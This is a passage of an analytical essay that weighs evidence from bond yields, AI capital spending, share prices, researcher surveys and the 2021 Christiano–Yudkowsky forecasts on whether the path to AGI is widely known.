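| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

Raising the chance of extinction from 0 to 100 per cent moved the predicted rate only from 5.8 to 6.3 per cent, so the method can't distinguish investors who expect a boom from those who expect a catastrophe.

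The actual 30-year real yield in the United States, the annual return on an inflation-linked government bond, was 1.6 per cent at the end of 2022. Chow and colleagues thought this could mean either that transformative AI was unlikely for the next 30 to 50 years or that bond investors were making a mistake worth about $1 trillion, since existing bonds lose value when yields rise. They leaned towards the first explanation because they considered the efficient-market hypothesis a reasonable starting point. They also mentioned that Christiano had publicly described betting against 30-year government bonds. A person can therefore share his gradualist view of technology and still think that bond prices are wrong.

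### Growth and interest rates in practice

Applying the formula requires evidence that interest rates rise with expected growth. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), by the same three authors, compared interest rates with professional forecasts of ten-year growth, using data from 89 countries. When forecasters raised their growth estimate by 1 percentage point, real rates rose by 0.2 to 1 point, or about 0.5 on average. At that average, growth of 30 per cent would still raise interest rates by around 15 points.

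But growth forecasts explained at most a tenth of the changes in interest rates. Forecasts of long-run growth also rarely change by more than a percentage point or two, so the data can't show whether the relationship would hold at 30 per cent growth. A 2026 version of the paper still finds that medium-term real rates rise with growth, but earlier studies, many using shorter-term rates or other measures of inflation, found a weak or negative relationship.

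Real yields have risen a lot since the original essay. *US-Anleihen* (2026), a German market report, gives a 30-year real yield of 3.19 per cent for 23 November 2026, about 1.6 percentage points higher than at the end of 2022. EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026) gives the ten-year figure for 2 December. If investors gave transformative AI almost no chance in 2022 and AI caused the whole rise since then, the essay's model implies that they would now see a 20 to 45 per cent chance of it by 2043.

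AI is unlikely to have caused the whole rise. *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026) reports that American prices rose by 3.8 per cent in the year to October, and that traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise its interest rate in December. *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) found that most of the increase in ten-year yields since February was in real yields, so higher expected inflation is not the main explanation. But a central bank also pushes up real yields when it raises rates to fight inflation. The ten-year real yield was even higher in January 2000, at 4.41 per cent, when few investors expected AGI.

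The Reuters columnist Mike Dolan argued in 2026 that the AI boom and rising borrowing costs are closely linked. Companies are investing enormous sums in AI, and investors expect faster productivity growth. On this account, AI raises interest rates because companies want more capital, even if households save as much as before.

In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) tested whether AI news could explain the rise in the natural rate, the real short-term interest rate once temporary shocks have passed. This rate has risen by about 1 percentage point since 2020, but its estimated changes during the three-day periods around major AI releases add up to a fall of 0.23 to 0.35 points. News around those releases therefore doesn't explain the rise. The method would miss the effect of AI news that comes at other times, such as the data-centre spending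 that companies often announce when they report their earnings.

### Why yields could stay low anyway

One problem with using bond yields to forecast AGI is that a correct bet may pay off too late to be useful. Suppose an investor is certain that AGI will arrive in 2030 and leave everyone either dead or very rich, so she bets that yields will rise. If other investors come to agree with her in 2028, she makes a profit and has two years to enjoy it. If they notice only when AGI arrives, she will be dead or already rich when the profit comes. Selling the bet to somebody who shares her view wouldn't help, because the buyer would have the same problem.

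Chow and his colleagues recognised this risk but pointed out that it requires a sudden takeoff. They also suggested that someone who expects to be dead or rich can borrow cheaply now and spend the money, which works even if the market never corrects itself.

Bond yields are a biased test of the dispute between Christiano, who expects a gradual takeoff, and Yudkowsky, who expects a sudden one. Low yields are better evidence against an approaching gradual takeoff than against a sudden one. In a gradual takeoff, investors would have years to change their minds, and early bets would make money. In a sudden takeoff, even people who knew what was coming would have little reason to bet on it, so yields could stay low until it happened.

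The bond market is also so large that a few believers can't move it by spending more. Tens of millions of savers would have to change their plans. Speculators can move prices with less money, but a fund that bets against bonds may lose its clients before it turns out to be right, a problem Shleifer and Vishny described. Someone who expects AI companies to prosper will often prefer to buy their shares, since the possible return is higher. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), a podcast recorded in March, Halperin discussed why Silicon Valley's growth expectations were not yet showing up in interest rates.

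Uncertainty about growth also pulls rates down, because people save more when they might turn out poorer than they expect. If V is the variance of growth, the formula becomes

r = ρ + σg − ½σ²V

Suppose expected growth rises from 2 to 5 per cent, while ρ stays at 1 per cent and σ at 1. Without uncertainty, the interest rate would double from 3 to 6 per cent. If growth in each year has a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, V is 0.0625 and the rate is 2.9 per cent, slightly lower than before anyone expected AI to matter. That is an extreme amount of uncertainty for a single year. But if people are unsure about the lasting growth rate, the uncertainty builds up over time, and a standard deviation of 4.6 points is enough to cancel the rise in the interest rate over 30 years.

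The distribution of the gains can have an even stronger effect. *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (Maresca, 2026) presents a model in which AI automates most human labour and growth rises from 2 to 11 per cent a year, yet the interest rate on safe assets falls to nearly zero. Shareholders receive most of the gains, while wage earners who keep their savings in safe bonds expect to be worse off, so they save more and the yield on those bonds falls. Chow and his colleagues had considered inequality and thought that the wealthy would largely determine interest rates, because they own most of the assets. Maresca's result depends on different people setting the prices of safe and risky assets.

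The level of real yields is weak evidence about AGI. Investors who expect AGI might push yields up or down, depending on how uncertain they are and who they think will gain. Central banks and government borrowing also affect yields.

### Thirty model releases

A more direct approach is to check whether yields change when developers release new models. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, did this for 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. In the July 2026 version, they found that yields on US government bonds fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and were still lower about six weeks later. For a bond that makes a single payment in 20 years, a fall of 0.1 percentage points raises the price by about 2 per cent.

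Other news also moves bond yields, so Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation with 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. They also corrected for testing many bonds at once, which makes a chance result more likely. With three weeks on either side of each date, random dates produced a result as extreme as the one for actual releases about 4 per cent of the time. With six weeks on either side, the figure was 13 per cent. The initial fall in yields is therefore unlikely to be chance, but it is less certain that the fall lasts.

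They then used Metaculus forecasts to separate good news about the pace of AI from bad. The median forecast date for AGI moved earlier around 17 of the releases and later around 13. Yields fell clearly only around the 17. Random dates produced a result this extreme less than 1 per cent of the time in the shorter period and 4 per cent of the time in the longer one. In the shorter period, long-term yields also tended to fall further when a release brought the forecast date forward by more.

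The sample of 30 releases is small, and some coincided with other large events, such as GPT-4's release four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Leaving out any single release made little difference, but the good-news result lost statistical significance when Andrews and Farboodi left out certain groups of two or three. For long-term bonds, the result held when they controlled for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news.

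The strangest part of the result is that yields fell, since Chow and his colleagues argue that good news about AI should raise them. Taken literally, the simplest model implies that the average release made investors either expect consumption to grow about 0.05 percentage points a year more slowly or cut their estimate of the annual chance of extinction or limitless abundance by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, that adds up to almost 1.5 points of growth or almost 3 points of annual probability. For their estimate to fall that much, it must have started at about 3 per cent or more, which seems implausible for 2022.

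Andrews and Farboodi tested whether changed expectations of extinction or limitless abundance could explain the rise in bond prices. They compared ordinary government bonds with inflation-linked ones that mature on the same day. Both would be worthless after extinction and unnecessary in a world of limitless abundance, so if investors had only lowered their estimate of the chance of such an outcome, both prices would have risen by the same percentage. Long-term ordinary bonds gained more than inflation-linked ones, so a change in that estimate can't fully explain the rise.

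Andrews and Farboodi discuss several other explanations for how yields could fall while growth expectations rise, including Maresca's. A related theory is that AI makes wealthy people wealthier, and they save a larger share of what they receive, which increases demand for safe assets. Faster growth could also improve the American government's finances and make its bonds safer, but the price of insurance against an American default barely moved around the releases, which counts against this explanation.

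None of these theories easily explains why yields didn't rise after bad news. Perhaps the bad news was not very bad. On another Metaculus question, whether AI would match human intelligence before 2040, the probability went up by an average of 1.3 points around the 17 good-news releases and by 0.5 points around the other 13. A release could disappoint people who expected a particular system soon and still make powerful AI seem more likely in the end.

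### If everyone knew, why would a release matter?

If investors had already known how good each new model would be and what it implied, its release would not have changed bond yields. The results therefore suggest that investors had not fully priced in the pace of AI progress, and that at least some of them think AI matters for the whole economy. The second part of the no-secrets premise is that actors know the payoff. The results suggest that investors take the payoff seriously but are still revising their estimates of it.

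The bond market's reaction to a model release is much weaker evidence about whether rival laboratories were surprised than about whether investors were. A bond trader may learn from a release what AI researchers had known for months. Developers can see which steps are worth taking even while bond traders are badly informed.

Yields also started to fall 10 to 15 trading days before the releases. Andrews and Farboodi point out that developers often give outside experts early access. If that explains the timing, some people traded on private knowledge about AI, or passed it to others who did. Such a secret can be valuable, since private investors held about $17 trillion of American government bonds at the start of 2023, and a fall of 0.1 percentage points in all yields would have raised the bonds' value by almost $70 billion. But the secret is about a finished product, will be public within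 weeks, and would not help anyone build AGI.

The average fall in yields across all 30 releases is also odd. If yields reliably fell around major releases, investors could buy bonds whenever they expected one, and their purchases would soon remove the pattern. Investors may not have noticed the pattern, or the sample may exaggerate it.

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren 2025) gives some reason to doubt the earlier sample of model releases. It expands that list to 47 models by adding many open-weight releases from companies such as Meta, Alibaba and Mistral. Yields fell by about 0.1 points around the 24 closed releases but rose by about the same amount around the 23 open-weight ones, so the change across all 47 was roughly zero.

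The difference between open and closed models was the most reliable of these results. Björkegren found no similar difference between strong and weak models, between Chinese and other open-weight models, or between releases that moved the AGI forecast earlier and later. Since open and closed models use much the same technology, he suggested that investors might be responding to who will receive the gains. This would fit Maresca's model, because a closed model leaves more of the gains with one company's shareholders than an open-weight model does, and that concentration lowers yields. If so, investors care about something close to the fifth part of the premise, whether anyone will hold a large advantage that others don't share.

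There are also more ordinary explanations. Companies that adopt open-weight models may need to borrow for their own computers, which would raise yields. The two kinds of release may also have coincided with different economic news. The two studies don't fully agree either, because Andrews and Farboodi got similar results when they added Meta and DeepSeek, whose main models were open-weight. With so few releases, the idea that investors distinguish shared from private advances is far from established.

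### A trillion dollars a year

Company spending is less ambiguous than bond yields, since managers who build a data centre must expect to use it. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, collected the capital spending of the five American companies that account for most AI infrastructure:

| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
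| Amazon | $64bn | $83bn | $132bn | $200bn | $285bn |
| Alphabet | $31bn | $53bn | $91bn | $180bn | $255bn |
| Microsoft | $24bn | $44bn | $65bn | $175bn | $250bn |
| Meta | $31bn | $39bn | $72bn | $135bn | $195bn |
| Oracle | $5bn | $7bn | $21bn | $65bn | $105bn |
| Total | $155bn | $226bn | $381bn | $755bn | $1,090bn |

The figures include some spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. The 2026 total equals 2.4 per cent of American economic output, compared with a peak of about 1.5 per cent for the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s.

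Wachter and Wachter asked how productive AI equipment must have become for this spending to make sense. They assumed that a quarter of the equipment wears out each year. On that assumption, the $155 billion the companies spent in 2022 was just enough to maintain equipment worth $620 billion. Their spending from 2024 to 2027 comes to about $2.45 trillion, enough to expand the stock to 2.7 times its old size and keep it there. In the model, companies want equipment in proportion to how productive it is, so its productivity must also have risen to 2.7 times its old level. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment*, Jessica Wachter explained that this figure applies to AI capital, not to the whole economy.

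A single jump of that size would add about 5 percentage points to American output by 2030. Wachter and Wachter also allowed for another jump in 2028 and another in 2029, each with a probability of 50 per cent, which could raise the total to as much as 58 points. They chose 50 per cent because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty, rather than estimating it from data. On these assumptions, they expected long-run growth of about 7 per cent a year. With ρ at 1 per cent, the simple formula would then give an interest rate of 8 per cent, but in their model the rate rises by only half a point because the outcome is so uncertain. Bond yields could therefore rise only slightly even if investors expected an enormous boom.

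The calculation shows what managers must expect if they are spending sensibly. They may be wrong, as many telecommunications companies were in the 1990s, or they may be spending because they fear a competitor will get ahead. Either way, the spending is strong evidence for the third and fourth parts of the premise. Five rich companies can act on the value of AI, and all have increased their spending at about the same time.

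In 2021 Christiano said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if AI investment jumped from a total of $100 billion in all of history to $1 trillion in a single year. These five companies are on course to pass $1 trillion a year, but the rise from $226 billion will have taken about three years, and no single company accounts for it. This growth is very fast, but it is closer to what Christiano expected than to the jump he described.

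The spending is weaker evidence of whether the companies know the path to AGI, which was Yudkowsky's worry. A data centre can run many training methods, including ones nobody has invented yet. Managers who build one are betting that computing power will be valuable, and they can be right even if the decisive method comes from somewhere else.

### Why share prices are hard to read

Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in Nvidia's share price around model releases, even though the leading developers buy its chips. Nvidia's shares often move by several per cent in a day for other reasons, so a modest effect would be hard to see.

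Chow and colleagues give several reasons why even a clear change in share prices would be hard to interpret. If AI kills everyone, shares become worthless, so a low price could mean investors expect either very weak AI or very dangerous AI. A successful developer might not keep its profits, because it has promised to limit them or because a government takes it over. The developer may also be a private company whose shares the public can't buy.

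Higher growth can even lower share prices. Suppose a company's profits grow by 2 per cent a year and investors require a return of 6 per cent. A standard formula values the company at 1/(0.06 − 0.02), or 25 times its annual profit. If AI raises profit growth to 5 per cent and the required return to 9 per cent, the value doesn't change. If the required return rises to 10.5 per cent instead, the company is worth only about 18 times its annual profit, even though its profits are growing faster.

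### DeepSeek and Nvidia

On 27 January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell by 17 per cent. The company lost almost $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company until then. Investors were alarmed that DeepSeek could build excellent models with far fewer chips than its American rivals used.

Little of this was new. DeepSeek's paper in late December had described the model underlying R1 and given the figure of less than $6 million for the final training run that newspapers repeated a month later. R1 and its own paper had been public since 20 January. American stock markets were open on each of the next four days, and Nvidia ended that week slightly above its close on the day before the December paper came out. The main change over the weekend was that DeepSeek got more attention. Its app reached the top of Apple's American download chart, and many investors heard of the company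 for the first time.

Important information about AI was therefore public for at least a week without being fully reflected in the share price of Nvidia, one of the world's most closely watched companies. But it would have been hard to profit from this. An investor who bet against Nvidia at the close on 27 December would have been down about 9 per cent in early January and up about 14 per cent a month after placing the bet. If he had held on until late June, when the shares reached a new record, he would have lost money.

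The later recovery also makes it unclear whether investors were right in January. Cheaper AI might reduce demand for chips, because each task needs fewer of them, or increase it, because people find many more tasks worth doing. Anyone could read DeepSeek's papers, but they did not show which would happen. On the day of the fall, Broadcom, which also supplies AI chips, fell by about the same percentage as Nvidia, while Apple and Meta rose. Investors evidently thought, perhaps wrongly, that cheap models would hurt companies that sell chips and help some of those that use AI.

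### Evergrande and Covid-19

In September 2021 Yudkowsky used late reactions in financial markets as an argument against Christiano. Share prices were falling sharply over the troubles of Evergrande, an indebted Chinese property company that he had been reading about for several weeks. He thought investors should have reacted earlier, and that they had also been late to react to Covid-19 and the American mortgage crisis. Financial markets have many more participants than AI or chipmaking and are much easier to enter. He asked why wise investment would make the economic effects of AI arrive early and smoothly if even financial markets react late and then swing wildly.

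Christiano replied that the market had fallen by 1.5 per cent between Friday's close and Tuesday's opening, after drifting down by 2.5 per cent over the previous two weeks (Christiano and colleagues). He invited readers to draw their own conclusions. Yudkowsky agreed that a change of about 2 per cent was close to noise and said he had meant the wider swings around that time.

Evergrande is a poor example for Yudkowsky. The company's shares had already lost more than three-quarters of their value that year, so the investors most directly affected had noticed the problem long before the wider market fell. Covid-19 is a better example. China locked down Wuhan on 23 January 2020, yet the S&P 500 reached a record high on 19 February and then lost about a third of its value in less than five weeks. But anyone who had sold at the first sign of every new disease would also have sold for SARS, swine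 flu and Ebola, and would have missed large gains each time.

These cases, like DeepSeek's, show that prices can react late to public information. They are weaker evidence about investment in technology. A trader who foresees a crash has to judge what everybody else will do and when, but a company that sees a profitable use for AI can build and sell the product even if investors take years to understand why it is profitable. Yudkowsky's comparison works better for steps towards AGI that bring in no revenue of their own, because whoever funds them depends, like the trader, on other people eventually agreeing.

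### Anthropic's flotation

Until late 2026, the public could not buy shares in Anthropic, so its value was hard to judge from outside. The company went public on 19 November at $83 a share and raised about $81 billion, more than any previous flotation. The Associated Press reported that the shares rose 17 per cent on the first day, which valued Anthropic at around $1.75 trillion. Fortune reported that they fell below $83 within a week but were about 45 per cent above that price by 4 December. At those prices, the company's value rose from under $1.5 trillion to more than $2.1 trillion in little more than a week.

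Nobody's knowledge of how to build AGI could have changed that much so quickly. Part of the explanation may be that Anthropic sold only about 5 per cent of its shares, so relatively few were available to buy, or to borrow for a bet against the company. With so few shares available, the most enthusiastic or most nervous investors can have a large effect on the price. One would also expect such swings if investors agree that AI is valuable but have little idea how much of that value Anthropic will keep.

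Even the lowest of these valuations is hard to reconcile with a belief that no developer will ever have an advantage. If every rival could offer the same models, competition would push prices down towards costs, and Anthropic would be worth roughly what it would cost to build another company like it. Investors who pay far more than that must expect it to keep an advantage over its rivals. This could be a secret method, but it could just as well be loyal customers, long-term contracts for chips or a team that works unusually well together. The share price can't show which of these advantages investors expected.

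## What researchers, forecasters and backers expect

Share prices reflect many things besides beliefs about AI, but researchers and investors also say directly what they expect. If the path to AGI were common knowledge, the people who study, build and fund AI would largely agree on it, but they don't, even though many of them now think AGI could be close.

### Surveys of researchers

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a large society of AI researchers, published a report that included a survey of 475 people, about two-thirds of whom worked at universities and a fifth at companies. Asked how likely it was that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI, 76 per cent answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". About six in ten thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would be symbolic ones, which use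 explicit rules and logic. No leading developer spends its money that way, so if these researchers are right, the key path is badly underfunded, as Yudkowsky worried.

The wording doesn't specify what counts as a current approach. OpenAI had released its first reasoning model only six months before the report, and some respondents may have been thinking of larger versions of GPT-4. If AGI comes from language models with several new training methods added, both the majority and the minority could say they were right. Academics also don't decide how much OpenAI or Google spends, and such a survey reaches few of the company leaders who do.

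The leading laboratories have misjudged the path too. In Burry, Clark and colleagues' *The AI revolution is here. Will the economy survive the transition?*, a written debate from January 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark recalls that in 2017 most people expected general AI to come from agents trained from scratch on increasingly hard tasks. DeepMind and OpenAI both trained agents this way in big projects to master computer games. The agents became superhuman at the games but at little else, while a few people bet correctly on training models on huge amounts of data. Clark adds that developers are now building agents again, this time on top of language models.

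A 2022 survey of language-technology researchers tested common knowledge more directly, because it also asked them to guess their peers' answers. Julian Michael and colleagues asked whether scaled-up versions of existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field. Among 327 active researchers, only 17 per cent agreed, but on average they guessed that 47 per cent would. The question was about language technology rather than AGI, but the result shows that researchers can greatly overestimate how many of their peers believe scaling is enough.

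Surveys about dates are even less stable. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey a year before. For automating every occupation, the 50 per cent date was 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close.

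### The dispute over language models

Dario Amodei of Anthropic is the clearest defender of scaling. In the February 2026 podcast episode *Dario Amodei*, he told Patel that he still held a hypothesis he had written down in 2017, "The Big Blob of Compute", that clever methods matter much less than a few basic ingredients. Mowshowitz's summary, *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, lists seven ingredients: computing power, the amount of data, its quality and range, the length of training, a training goal that works at large scale, and two technical conditions related to normalisation. Amodei gave a 90 per cent chance that these would produce what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre within ten years. If he is right, there is little room for a secret ingredient, although one company may still be much better than another at supplying the known ones.

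Patel pointed out that scaling had become harder to follow from outside. In the GPT-3 era, anyone could estimate a larger model's performance from the published scaling laws. He said no comparable law was publicly known for reinforcement learning, which has produced much of the recent progress. Only companies that have run the experiments can make that estimate. The general path could therefore be public while the performance gain from the next step is partly secret.

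Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, told Patel in September 2025 that he considered language models a dead end. They learn to predict what a person would say, whereas he thinks intelligence requires a goal and constant learning from the results of one's own actions. When Patel raised this view with Amodei, Amodei agreed that how people learn is a puzzle but thought it probably didn't matter. Yann LeCun, who left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist in late 2025, has long argued that larger language models won't reach human-level intelligence. He wants to build "world models", which learn to predict what will happen in the physical world, and he described a design in a public paper in 2022.

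If Sutton or LeCun is right, the path to AGI is published but widely disbelieved, as scaling was in 2019. Ilya Sutskever's position is closer to Thiel's idea of a secret. He argued in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* that people generalise far better than models do. He said he had opinions about why, but that this was one of the machine-learning ideas researchers could no longer discuss freely. He also thought that there were now more AI companies than ideas, because scaling had drawn everyone into doing the same thing. Other approaches can therefore go almost unexplored even in a crowded field. Byrnes's forecast of a very fast takeoff starts from a similar belief that a better kind of AI remains undiscovered.

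Lambert (2026) takes a middle position in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*. He expects AI to become superhuman at the engineering involved in training models, which will make experiments much easier but won't change the nature of the models much. He thinks good ideas in software could then become much more valuable than good execution. That would help a small group with a secret, because it could test its idea without hiring a hundred engineers. But a rival who heard about the idea could also copy it faster.

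### Money for undisclosed ideas

Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 and said its first product would be a safe superintelligence. In September 2024, when it had about ten employees, it raised $1 billion at a reported valuation of $5 billion. In April 2025 it raised another $2 billion at a reported $32 billion. Thinking Machines, founded by former OpenAI staff, raised $2 billion in July 2025, about three months before it released a product. LeCun's new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence, announced in March 2026 that it had raised just over $1 billion.

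These sums support the part of the premise about who can act. A well-known researcher who disagrees with the main companies can raise a billion dollars within months, and so can pursue an unusual idea without first convincing Google. But the same investments suggest some backers doubt the path is already known. They would have little reason to value Safe Superintelligence at $32 billion if they thought it could only do what OpenAI was doing, with far less money.

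But backers don't have to think Sutskever is probably right. Suppose the company will be worth $1 trillion if his idea works and nothing if it fails. A valuation of $32 billion is fair if the chance of success is 3.2 per cent, ignoring the wait for a return and any later sale of shares. Investors may also have expected to get their money back by selling the company for its team. Meta tried to buy the company in 2025 and, after Sutskever refused, hired its chief executive, Daniel Gross.

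Safe Superintelligence also shows how hard it is to apply Yudkowsky's test of spending on the key path. The company has the $1 billion that the test mentions, but outsiders don't know what it is working on, so they can't tell whether a rival has already spent $100 million on the same thing. Its $3 billion is also small compared with spending on the main path. The five largest American spenders are forecast to spend that much about every day and a half in 2026.

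### Forecasts that moved by years

According to Limitless Podcast's notes for an earlier interview, Dwarkesh Patel gave a 60 per cent chance of AGI by 2040. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. Earlier in 2026, he would have said this was at least most of a decade away.

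Progress in mathematics was an important reason. In 2024 models could barely solve any problems in a school competition. In autumn 2026 a model took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which a foundation had offered $1 million each. Patel thinks AI research rewards the same strengths, namely persistence and the ability to connect ideas from different areas. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that very little evidence shows AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Patel answers that AI companies don't need new theory, only training recipes that work. The Epoch AI test in which models failed to reinvent a recent training technique is evidence against him, at least for models available in the summer of 2026.

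Patel also describes an argument by the AI researcher Sholto Douglas that somebody could have invented the transformer two years earlier. Many researchers had already seen the value of attention, its central mechanism. If Douglas is right, well-funded laboratories missed one of the most valuable ideas in AI for two years. AI that is good at combining published ideas should shorten such delays. But the developer with the best unreleased model would probably find the combinations first, so secrets could become more common and shorter-lived.

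Other forecasters changed their predictions when they learned what had been happening inside Anthropic. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* reports that Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project had expected an AI that could take over AI research in about 2030, but changed this to 2027 after METR reported on Anthropic's pace of progress. Kokotajlo had put the chance of trends speeding up as much as they did at about 4 per cent. If these forecasters were right to change their views so much, Anthropic's staff had known something important that well-informed outsiders did not. Mowshowitz disagreed, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the acceleration for months. He thought the forecasters had failed to believe public information.

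Some of what insiders know is not public. HotAir's *How Soon Will AI Dramatically Change the Economy?* (2026) quotes Patel's account of an Anthropic employee who expected AI to beat humans at AI research within nine months. The employee said this was based on inside information, but wouldn't say whether that information was about a new model or a test result. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) explains that he invited researchers from what he called "openish" companies because he wanted to discuss the state of the art in detail. An insider who knows how well a method works has an edge over investors, but rivals may know the same about their own models.

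Christiano has changed his dates dramatically. In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gives a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year. Mowshowitz notes in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that, apart from the timing, Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016. Christiano wants companies to pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models' weights and their research secrets. His proposal assumes that companies have methods worth stealing and that a thief could soon use them. The second assumption fits his old view that a private lead is hard to keep.

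Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has changed his forecast much less. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gives 2040 as his median date for full automation. He sees a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI research will accelerate itself enormously within three years on a fixed stock of chips, while Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50 per cent. Both understand the proposed mechanism, but Erdil thinks the evidence for it is too weak.

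Investors can disagree about how likely the acceleration is and still fund the same project. If a project costs $10 billion and would bring in $100 billion if the acceleration happened, it is worth $20 billion to an investor who puts the chance of that at 20 per cent and $50 billion to one who puts it at 50 per cent, so both would fund it. Investors can also agree to fund automated research without knowing what it will discover. Kokotajlo expects the weaknesses of current models, such as their need for far more data than people need, to disappear quickly once AI does the research. If he is right, developers only need to know how to build an AI that can look for the rest of the path to AGI.

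### The olympiad bet

The 2021 debate also produced forecasts that events have since tested. The best known is about the International Mathematical Olympiad, in which school students try to solve six hard problems and about 8 per cent of contestants win gold. Christiano gave less than an 8 per cent chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold under exam conditions in any year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16 per cent. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* sets out Christiano's terms, which put only credibility at stake. Because a gold medal was twice as likely on Yudkowsky's figures, it would earn him one "bit" of credit, meaning that someone who had trusted the two men equally could then give him twice as much weight. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained only about a tenth more weight (0.92 / 0.84 = 1.10).

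Yudkowsky won, and Christiano conceded. On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems, and Google DeepMind announced the same result two days later. Willison (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, notes that both scored 35 points out of 42, missing only the sixth problem. Google had entered officially and the organisers certified its result, while OpenAI ran its own test, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025).

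He did better on a separate forecast, a 4 per cent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem. He had defined the hardest problem as the sixth, unless the sixth was algebra and the third was combinatorics, in which case it was the third. That exception applied in 2024, when DeepMind's system solved the sixth problem but not the third. The system also took up to three days on some problems, well beyond the exam's time limit.

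The tie between OpenAI and Google at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is weak evidence against secrets, because the exam could hardly have separated them. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already do, and that the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved. Two models of quite different ability could therefore both have scored 35. The contest also takes place only once a year, so one company could have reached gold-medal standard ten months before its rival and still have announced it in the same week.

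How the two companies won is more informative. Christiano based the bet on a challenge that asked for formal proofs a computer could check, which DeepMind's 2024 system produced. A year later, both companies' systems wrote ordinary proofs in English. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes OpenAI's Alexander Wei as saying the company had not used a narrow method designed for the task. So the path to gold was not obvious in 2021, but two rivals took it at about the same time once general reasoning models began to work.

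Christiano had written in advance that the result would be weak evidence about progress in crowded fields, because theorem proving had attracted little investment. He nevertheless expected a gold medal to raise his probability of a fast takeoff from 30 to 50 per cent. The bet is mainly evidence about the speed of AI progress, which was faster than he expected. People also misjudged the medal's significance. In 2023 Patel asked the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson whether an AI that could win gold would be AGI. Sanderson expected it to be one more benchmark, and in Patel's *Grant Sanderson*, recorded in 2026, Patel agreed that Sanderson had been right.

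### Nvidia's markup

In the 2021 debate, Christiano said that Nvidia sold its chips for ten times what they cost and guessed that its lead wouldn't last, since Google had quickly caught up with its own chips. He predicted that Nvidia's shares would do worse than those of other companies exposed to AI, and offered TSMC as a comparison. Yudkowsky made no forecast, but had asked how Nvidia could keep such a markup if competition worked as Christiano thought.

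Over the next twelve months Christiano was narrowly right, as Nvidia's shares fell by about two-fifths and TSMC's by about a third. After that he was very wrong, and by the end of 2025 Nvidia's shares had risen to about eight times their September 2021 price and TSMC's to about two and a half times. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products, rose from 65 per cent in the financial year that ended in January 2022 to 75 per cent three years later. On average, the company went from charging about 2.9 times its direct costs to 4 times.

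Christiano also expected computing to get cheaper as the markup shrank. But Clark says demand from AI has raised the price of ordinary computers. Part of Nvidia's profit therefore comes from a shortage rather than its lead over other chip designers. Rivals have also made some progress. In October 2025, Anthropic announced plans to use up to a million of Google's chips.

This failed forecast is evidence that a company can keep a lead without having a secret. Everyone knew that AI chips were valuable, and Google, Amazon and AMD all spent heavily on competing designs. Nvidia kept its advantage through software that developers already used, long experience and early orders for scarce factory capacity. Christiano was right that large returns attract competitors, but he overestimated how soon those competitors would bring the price down.

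### Investment and coding assistants

Christiano's forecast of "rapidly increasing investment in AI" has come true. When he said that spending would eventually reach trillions of dollars, largely in the hope of future profit, Yudkowsky replied that this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" under his own model. The five largest American spenders are forecast to invest about $755 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027. Michael Burry, the investor who foresaw the American mortgage crisis, is sceptical of the spending.

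The forecast mostly concerns whether companies can act and how quickly they do. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) explains that they could act so fast because factories were already making nearly 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for games, and could switch to AI chips. Hundreds of AI startups have raised $100 million or more, but only five companies have been able to spend the billions needed for a leading model. The article judges that three of those five have spent the money without success, and it blames Meta's failure on poor management. Whatever the cause, a company can know the general path and pay for it without becoming one of the leaders.

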